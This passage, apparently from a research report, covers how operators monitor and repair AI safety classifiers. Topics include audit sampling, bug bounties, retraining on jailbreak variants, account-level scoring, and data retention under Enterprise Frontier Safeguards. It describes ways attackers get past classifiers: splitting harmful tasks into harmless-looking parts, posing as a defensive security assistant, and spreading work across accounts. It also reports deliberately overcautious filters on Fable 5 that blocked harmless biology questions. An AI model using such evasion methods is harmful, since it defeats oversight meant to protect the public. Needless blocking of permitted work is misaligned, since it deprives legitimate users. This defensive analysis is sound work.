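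The effect of an empty reply depends on how the operator's software scores it. Leong's software scored it as 1, so at first several models seemed to classify everything as dangerous. Software that scored it as 0 would let every such exchange through.

Other researchers have had similar problems. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, reports that models that always reason use up a 10-token limit before they reach a verdict. In work unrelated to safety, *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) found that 42 of 234 first attempts by a reasoning model came back empty. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a guard model that blocks almost everything but appeared to block nothing, because the researchers' software read the verdict from the wrong position in the output.

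These failures are much easier to detect than a wrong score. The operator can count empty and malformed replies, separately for each type of traffic, and treat them as errors. For guard models that answer with one of two labels, *Unread or Unenforced?* recommends checking that the two labels together have nearly all of the probability at the position where the software reads the verdict. The operator can also regularly send known violations through the live system, which would probably have exposed the switched-off filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms within days instead of 11 months.

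### Comparison with labels, reports and bounties

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on scores or embeddings | A large change in traffic, within minutes | Harmless changes set them off, and rare evasion doesn't |
| Disagreement between classifiers | Violations that only one classifier recognises | Classifiers can share a weakness |
| Invalid replies | A monitor that gives no verdict | Says nothing about wrong verdicts |
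| Audit samples | The miss rate itself | Needs many labels when violations are rare |
| User reports | Harm that a victim or outsider notices | People who wanted the output don't report it |
| Bug bounties | A working way past the classifier | Doesn't show how many people use it |

Of these methods, only audit samples directly measure what the classifier misses, but they are slow. Suppose recall at the company in the earlier example falls from 78% to 39%, so that misses rise from 220 to 610 a day. If reviewers label 10,000 random unflagged exchanges every day, they will find about 1.5 misses a week before the change and 4.3 after it. An alarm set at five or more misses a week would catch the change in its first week only about 42% of the time, and would give a false alarm in roughly one week out of 50. Sampling disagreements and near-threshold exchanges more heavily would help, as long as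 the operator weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Model labels can also speed up detection. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to continuous monitoring, which shortened the average time to an alarm in tests on question answering. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates. As with prevalence estimates, the gain would be smaller for rare violations.

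User reports are easy to collect and sometimes reveal what no classifier caught, as when a lead from WhatsApp started OpenAI's investigation in Cambodia. But a fall in reports is weak evidence that violations have fallen, because reports at Pinterest correlated only loosely with measured violations. Complaints about refusals are more dependable, since honest users have a reason to make them, but they reveal false alarms rather than missed violations.

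Participants in a bug bounty search for gaps in the classifier on purpose, so the operator doesn't have to wait for a rare failure to appear in ordinary traffic. A successful report includes a working example, which lets the operator confirm the failure the same day. The operator can then search its stored logs for similar exchanges to find out whether anyone else has already used the same gap.

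## How, and how fast, can a classifier be repaired?

One example from a bounty report is rarely enough to retrain a classifier, so the operator has a language model write variants of it and then checks their labels. If the missed examples score just below the threshold, lowering it may be enough. Otherwise, the operator retrains the classifier, tests the new version on harmless traffic and old attacks, deploys it, and then uses it to search the stored logs.

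### The repair cycle in practice

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor repairs a guard model it runs for customers. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new kind of miss and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then take five hours to write about 4,000 training examples and three hours to check them. Training takes another six hours, which brings the total to 16. Two of the six repairs the paper describes in detail needed an extra training stage of about eight hours. Doing the same work by hand took 40 to 90 hours.

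About half of the new examples are harmless. When Sangfor trained the model to catch requests for help with illegal gambling, for instance, it included harmless questions about gambling so that the model wouldn't flag the whole subject. Sangfor also ran the old model on the new examples, kept all those the old model misclassified or classified with low confidence, and discarded many of the easy ones.

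On the gambling test set, recall rose from 43% to 99% and the false positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. In another case, the old model already caught 97% of violations disguised as role play, but it also flagged 67% of harmless exchanges in the test set. The repair cut this false positive rate to 1.7%.

Between April and June 2026, this process closed 14 of 15 new gaps. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples perform poorly in such languages. Sangfor's staff then took over.

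### Which delay matters most?

The 16 hours start when staff confirm a gap, but violations get through from the day someone first uses it:

violations that get through = violations per day × (days to discovery + days to repair).

In the earlier example, a fall in recall from 78% to 39% let through an extra 390 violations a day, and each weekly audit had about a 42% chance of detecting the fall. Detection would therefore take 1/0.42 weeks on average, or about 17 days. The table compares this with an invented delay of two days for a bounty report.

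| Discovery | Repair | Extra violations |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, 17 days | By hand, 3 days | 7,800 |
| Audit, 17 days | Automated, 1 day | 7,020 |
| Bounty report, 2 days | By hand, 3 days | 1,950 |
| Bounty report, 2 days | Automated, 1 day | 1,170 |

With slow discovery, automating the repair prevents only 10% of the extra violations. With fast discovery, it prevents 40%.

Repair time matters more if the disguise is spreading, because daily violations are highest just before the repair. Suppose violations start at 10 a day and double every four days. About 1,800 get through in 20 days and 1,250 in 18, so finishing the repair two days sooner prevents 30% of the violations.

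### How much can a classifier learn from one example?

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed fast repair as an alternative to building a classifier that resists every attack. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. They tested six known jailbreak strategies against three language models, with Llama Guard 2 screening the inputs. For each strategy, they took one successful example, had another model write 1,000 variants, and retrained Llama Guard 2 on them. They then set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

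The success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for attacks using altered versions that the guard model had not seen. An attack that used to work half the time would now work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% in an altered one.

Across both test sets, the average success rate was 12% when the team retrained on copies of the single examples and about 1.3% when it used the full set of generated variants. Filtering by text patterns also worked well on the original strategies, but its performance dropped more on the altered versions.

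The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker was studying the repaired classifier and adapting to it. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the team tested this on WildChat, which also supplied harmless training examples, so the result may be partly due to the guard model's familiarity with WildChat.

Later work supports the main finding. After Sangfor's six repairs, F1 rose from 71–82 to 92–97 on versions of three jailbreak techniques reproduced from research papers. Ming and colleagues did not train on these versions, but the test may not be fully independent because Sangfor's staff also learn about new techniques from research papers. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its guard model reached its best defence rate against new attacks after a median of 2 small updates (range 2 to 38), with complex attacks taking longer. F1 on familiar prompts stayed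 at 85% to 86%.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers twice in the summer of 2026, first to block more and then to block less. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the first change. The company released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

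The company then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. That period included a review with the government, so it doesn't show how long the repair itself took.

The new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. The company also reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the repair made programmers' work harder to withhold help that was available elsewhere. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variants.

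Many of Fable 5's false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, and a weaker model answered them instead.

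Users complained immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the switch to a weaker model, but the question soon worked normally. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes an immunologist who triggered it with standard cancer terminology. Bai's *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post loosely connected to cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that the filters were deliberately conservative and still stricter than ideal.

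The second change came on 7 August, 59 days after launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions triggered a switch to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the switch, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't report what share the classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more violations through.

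### Deciding what to repair first

Anthropic has also invited security researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale to rate jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical).

The rating combines four scores. Two measure what an attacker gains: how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools and how many tasks it works on. The other two measure how easily someone can turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily other people can obtain it. The sum sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic says it will begin temporary measures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

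A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a rating of 0, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021 would have been serious, but now every scanner can detect it. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, the technique in the Amazon report would probably also get a 0, yet it led to a 19-day suspension. An agreed scale might have given the company and the government a common basis for judging it. But a jailbreak's rating can fall just because other companies have released more capable models.

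### Correcting verdicts without retraining

An operator can also correct a classifier's mistakes without changing the classifier. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Thiago Sandoval and Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin train probes on a safety classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be correct under the operator's policy. The system reverses any verdict with an estimate below 50%.

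One probe checks "safe" verdicts and another checks "unsafe" ones, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict flags something harmless. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a single shared probe did.

| Classifier | Test set | Misses caught | Harmless flagged, before | Harmless flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
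| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuardMix | 35% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 29% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 55% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The two largest gains came with more false alarms. Llama Guard's false-alarm rate on the first test set rose by 3.1 percentage points, which would mean about 310,000 more false alarms a day in the example with 10 million exchanges. The "misses caught" column doesn't subtract any correct flags that the system reversed by mistake. Some of the gain comes from applying a policy that the classifiers were not trained on, and GPT-5 Nano supplied the reference labels.

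The probes themselves need repair when traffic changes. In a simulation with Llama Guard 3, Sandoval and Topcu added harm categories that the probes had not been trained on. After an alarm, the operator labels 300 exchanges, updates the probes and tests them on another 300. The operator accepts the update if, compared with before the change, recall is at most five percentage points lower and the false positive rate is at most five points higher. The operator can make up to four attempts, using at most 1,500 labels.

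This worked in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels. But "repaired" overstates the result, since the update improved recall in only 44 of the 79, and the median change was 1.4 points. The rest passed because performance was already within the tolerance, or close enough to pass by chance. With 300 test labels, the measured recall had a standard error of three to seven points.

If the operator can't repair the probes within the budget, they fine-tune the classifier. In the one case the researchers tried, fine-tuning raised recall by about six points but caused too many false alarms in four of five runs. Refitting the probes afterwards brought all five runs within the limits.

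The small label budget is enough only if attacks are common. The median alarm came when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic, so labeling 300 random exchanges would yield about 35 examples of it. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack, those 300 would almost certainly include none.

### How repairs go wrong

Repairing a classifier to catch a new threat can make it worse at catching earlier ones. Sangfor's system deploys a new version automatically only if F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and F1 on earlier threats has fallen by no more than five points. Each retraining also includes examples of every past threat, which has kept earlier repairs effective. F1 on the first threat was 96.7 after the repair for that threat and 96.2 five repairs later.

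But these tests can't include attacks that nobody has discovered yet. When Sangfor trained its model to catch misinformation about territorial claims, F1 on a jailbreak technique that uses logical notation fell from 78.2 to 70.8. Later, an extra training stage improved F1 on all five threats the model had learned but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on the sixth, which Sangfor had not yet addressed.

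Another risk is retraining the classifier only on what the system already detects. Confirmed flags add more of the violations the classifier can already find. If developers also label unflagged exchanges as harmless, they train it to treat the violations it missed as harmless. The automatic detector in *AdaptiveGuard* looks for unusual prompts. It never triggered an update when Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text. Sangfor's own system looks for clusters of at least 30 unfamiliar exchanges, so it could miss a disguise that only a few people use.

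A repair system can also learn from false evidence. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak research and updates its knowledge bases without human intervention, but Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat, partly to make it harder for attackers to poison the training data.

False alarms can also build up. If each repair raised the false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points, ten repairs would add about 50,000 false alarms a day on a service with 10 million daily exchanges. Honest users may switch to another service as a result. I know of no figures on how many people left Fable 5, but biologists who needed it for research had an obvious reason to leave. When such users leave, the operator also loses their harmless traffic and their complaints.

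### Can fast repair replace robustness?

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how repairing classifiers could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Their hypothetical developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, updates its classifiers every 24 hours, and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month.

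The argument is based on how long misuse takes. If someone makes *Q* harmful requests a day and needs *E*(*r*) days to get *r* of them past the safeguards, the total time is

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*).

For example, a project of 60 requests, at two a day, takes 30 days. If evading the classifier adds 60 days, the project takes 90. A universal jailbreak cuts the evasion time almost to zero, but the person still needs 30 days to make the requests, and the developer can respond during that time.

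In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appears. If repair takes one month, that leaves two months to discover the jailbreak. They call the one-month period arbitrary and the parameters highly uncertain. They also assume that it doesn't attract more people to attempt misuse, which seems optimistic for a jailbreak that spreads publicly.

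Daily updates could slow an attacker down further. If a novice can use only three answers a day and each jailbreak works for only one day, 60 answers require 20 different jailbreaks. But this works only if the developer finds each jailbreak within a day. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private and gets past the output classifier could use the same one for all 60. The team suggests testing the updates by giving variants of a successful jailbreak to several red-teamers and measuring how much each obtains before the next update.

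Clymer and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both accept that the argument is much weaker when a few answers can cause serious harm. Fast repair works reasonably well for phishing, where each email does limited damage and stopping the next thousand is worthwhile even if the first hundred got through. But it can't undo a single answer that gives an expert the missing step in a weapons project.

For that kind of harm, a company needs to know how often at least one gap is open. Sangfor faced 15 new threats in two months, or about one every four days. If each opens a gap that lasts 20 days, about five gaps are open at any time. Closing each gap within three days reduces the average to 0.75, but if gaps appear at random, at least one is still open about 53% of the time. An attacker would have to find it, and not every gap would expose something dangerous. Still, a company that can't tolerate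 a single miss has to make gaps rare or withhold the capability, as Anthropic did when it blocked almost all biology questions at launch.

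## What can be detected only across many exchanges?

Repairing a classifier doesn't help when no single exchange breaks the rules. The Iranian surveillance developer described earlier split his projects into web development tasks, and a classifier that checks them one at a time may flag none of them. A company that looks at everything an account has done may still recognise the projects by combining signs that are weak on their own.

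### Adding up weak evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of an exchange, LR, is how many times more likely it is to come from an attacker than from an honest user. If exchanges are independent for each kind of user, then

odds after *n* exchanges = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 100,000, and each of its 50 exchanges has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. One exchange raises the odds to about 1 to 83,000, still too low to act on. All 50 together multiply the original odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, which raises them to about 1 to 11. After 64 such exchanges, the account is more likely than not to belong to an attacker.

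In practice, the evidence is weaker because exchanges from one account are related. Someone who has asked about a login system will probably ask follow-up questions about it, whether they are attacking it or maintaining it. If the 50 exchanges form five sessions and only the first exchange in each session adds new evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and reach 1 to 40,000.

In a simple model, scores are normally distributed and any two from the same account have a correlation of *ρ*. Then *n* exchanges provide as much evidence as

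*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 50 exchanges are worth about 8.5, and even an endless supply is worth only 10. Ten independent exchanges would multiply the odds by about 6. A company that ignored the correlation would accuse many people on evidence it had counted several times over.

Longer records don't help separate attackers from honest specialists whose exchanges look just like theirs. Suppose a million accounts include 10 attackers and 1,000 such specialists, all security researchers. For every 10 attackers with a record as suspicious as the one above, there would be 1,000 researchers and about 110 other users, so the odds that such an account belongs to an attacker would be 1 to 111 instead of 1 to 11. Another 50 exchanges would rule out nearly all the other users but only improve the odds to 1 to 100. To do better, the company needs evidence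 that separates attackers from researchers, such as whether the owner of a system has agreed to a test.

Attackers can also divide their work among accounts. If 50 exchanges are split evenly among ten accounts, each account has only five, and its odds rise by a factor of 2.5. The company can recover the rest of the evidence by linking the accounts, for example through a shared payment card, device or network address, or through nearly identical prompts. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts had a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some trait, that trait would link 500,000 pairs by coincidence. Some real links are also innocent, as when colleagues share an office network.

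### An operation against 50 organisations

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an espionage operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations, including government agencies in several countries. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. They ran several lines of work in parallel, including break-ins, developing malware, searching for flaws in security products, and collecting public documents.

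A lead AI agent divided reconnaissance and the work that followed a break-in among many subagents. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, so each session could continue where an earlier one had stopped.

Many of these parts would look ordinary on their own. An agent that takes apart a network device's software could be working for a security researcher, and one that downloads public military contract notices could be working for a supplier. The people also resembled specialists. One had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive security job at another. The saved files could help a monitor, though, because a session that loads stolen passwords and a list of targets contains much of the campaign's context.

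Some parts of the operation looked harmful on their own. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A classifier might detect either theft from a single exchange, but that exchange wouldn't show that the same group was also working on dozens of other targets.

An earlier case fits the pattern more closely. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations in 2025, with a handful of confirmed break-ins. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers a major AI-led cyberattack*, the attackers split their tasks into small prompts and presented Claude as a defensive security assistant.

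### Scores for whole accounts

The simplest way to combine evidence is to keep a running total for each account. Since multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, the company can update the total *S* after each exchange:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log LRₜ).

Keeping the total from falling below zero matters when someone steals an account. Suppose an honest customer's exchanges lower the total by 0.1 each on average. Without a minimum, the total would be −100 after 1,000 exchanges, and a thief whose exchanges each added 0.18 could send about 550 before it returned to zero. With a minimum of zero, 50 of the thief's exchanges in a row raise the total to about 9, much as they would on a new account. If the owner keeps using the account, their exchanges lower the total again, so separate totals for each device or network address may work better.

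A company can do this without keeping any conversations. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. But without the text, a company can't rescore old conversations with a better classifier, and the existing scores cover only the signs someone thought to measure at the time.

### Clusters and summaries

Clustering can reveal patterns that nobody specified in advance. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries by their embeddings, and has a model name the groups and arrange them in a hierarchy. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that generated spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation violated the company's policy, but many accounts were using similar prompts. To protect privacy, Clio normally leaves out groups with too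 few users, so it is better suited to detecting widespread misuse than a lone attacker.

Microsoft also describes reusing a conversation's embedding for other classification tasks, with a small neural network trained for each one. This costs much less than making a separate language model request for every task, but may be less accurate.

*Hierarchical summarisation* keeps more of the sequence of events. Anthropic described it in early 2025 as a way to monitor Claude's use of computers. Models summarise each interaction, then summarise those summaries to describe what an account is doing overall. This can expose a click farm, for example, where each click is harmless but thousands of them defraud advertisers.

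If an account has 50 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, summarizing each one in 100 tokens reduces the material from 100,000 tokens to 5,000, which a model or a person can read much more easily. But a summary may leave out a detail that only becomes important beside another exchange, such as the name of a company that appears in both. A model reading the summaries can't recover that detail unless it can go back to the original text. The one-sentence explanations in Claude's self-assessments could serve as a first layer of summaries, but they would have the same weakness.

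Companies have not yet automated the whole process. In October 2026, Anthropic listed fully automated attack investigations as a goal for 1 January 2027, which suggests that people still do much of this work. The company wants a system that can investigate patterns across many users and interactions with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

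### Tests with divided tasks

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) tests whether a monitor can recognise a harmful task that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. The tasks include answering questions, generating images and using software. The monitor reads the parts in order and judges them together. A small language model with carefully written instructions achieved a defence success rate of 93%, better than a reasoning model, and still worked when the researchers mixed in unrelated tasks.

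This is encouraging, but the monitor received all the parts of a task as one sequence. A company would first have to work out which exchanges belong together, perhaps across several accounts and weeks. If one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would also flag about 1,000 honest accounts for each attacker.

### Why Anthropic began to keep more data

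All of these methods except the running score need stored text, at least for a while. Many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic deleted their prompts and Claude's answers instead of storing them. Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

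The policy gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. It also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns that classifiers can detect only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without a record of the customer's normal behavior.

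Stored logs also let the company draw audit samples and search for earlier uses of a newly reported jailbreak.

A 30-day window is long enough to cover only some attacks. Anthropic found that one attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks, while another ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. A slower project could mostly escape notice. If the 50 exchanges in the first example were spread evenly over 100 days, a 30-day window would contain 15 of them, and the odds would reach only about 1 to 6,500. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has not argued for 30 days specifically. A longer window would catch more slow projects, but it would also expose more private text if someone broke into the logs.

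### The objections

The policy applied to every customer with a zero-retention agreement who wanted these models, and presumably nearly all of them were honest. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can, through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. These controls limit casual snooping, but a bank or law firm may have a duty not to let outsiders hold or read the material at all.

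CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That claim is probably too broad, since the regulation allows storage for some purposes. Help Net Security is more specific, reporting that firms would have had to tell customers that another company held their data, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules for sensitive material.

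In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes a report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. If cautious customers move to a service that retains no data, Anthropic loses their business and their traffic is no safer.

There is still a strong case for retaining some text, because a company can't look for patterns in text it has deleted. It is less clear how much retention helps in practice. In its explanations, Anthropic describes the kinds of attack it can detect from stored logs but doesn't say how many it has detected this way.

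### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it developed with more than 100 customers. A public beta for eligible organisations opened on 23 November. The 30-day requirement remains, but the customer can store the data in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.

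Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the encrypted records may contain prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, and that even the customer's staff can't read them directly. On the Claude Platform, the arrangement covers requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for developers. It doesn't automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch results and sessions with managed agents.

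Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. They also look for agents that go beyond what their users intended. Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that Amazon or Google operates the safeguards on some of their own platforms, and that the data there never leaves the cloud provider's environment.

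When the software finds a possible problem, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, a case lists the type of harm, its status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. The customer's team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which receives an alert and other monitoring metadata but not the text.

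| | Zero retention | 30-day retention | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Nobody, with exceptions for law and misuse | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer |
| Automated search across exchanges | Saved classifier results only | Yes | Yes |
| Who reviews flagged text | Usually nobody | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff |
| What the provider learns | Classifier results | Contents of flagged conversations | Alerts, metadata and the customer's reports |

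OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August. The system checks related interactions for misuse and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers. Customers can store the data themselves or let OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys the customers control.

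The change left a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, which Anthropic had judged inadequate in June. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, these customers keep zero retention on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. Anthropic may have thought that large, known companies posed less risk than other users, but attackers also have reason to steal these companies' credentials.

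### What the provider can no longer check

Under EFS, Anthropic can learn from customers' reports how many of its flags were correct. But it can't read unflagged exchanges, so it can't label a random sample itself to get around the selective labels problem. It has also promised not to train its classifiers on this data, so a new disguise in a customer's traffic won't become a training example.

The reports may be unreliable too. A bank and a software company may judge the same transcript differently, and either could have too few people to review its alerts. A customer may be reluctant to report its own employee or to admit that someone stole its keys. If the customer itself is responsible, the alert goes to the wrongdoer. Anthropic at least receives its own copy of the alert, and it decides which organisations are eligible.

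Attacks that cross company boundaries are harder to handle. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. In an earlier attack, he had switched to the victim's own access keys as soon as he had them. If 50 suspicious exchanges were spread evenly across ten customers' keys, each customer's store would contain only five. A search of each store would find little, and Anthropic would receive no alerts to connect. Anthropic would need the software to share weaker signals between customers, which would reveal more about what each customer was doing.

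Without reading any text, Anthropic could recover some of what it has lost. Each customer could label a random sample of unflagged exchanges and report only the number of violations. If 100 customers of similar size each checked 300 and found none, the combined 30,000 would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one unflagged exchange in 10,000 was a violation. That bound is too weak to estimate recall well when violations are already that rare. Planted tests would be more informative. With a customer's agreement, Anthropic could spread known attack sequences over several sessions and accounts, then count how many produce a Safety Case.
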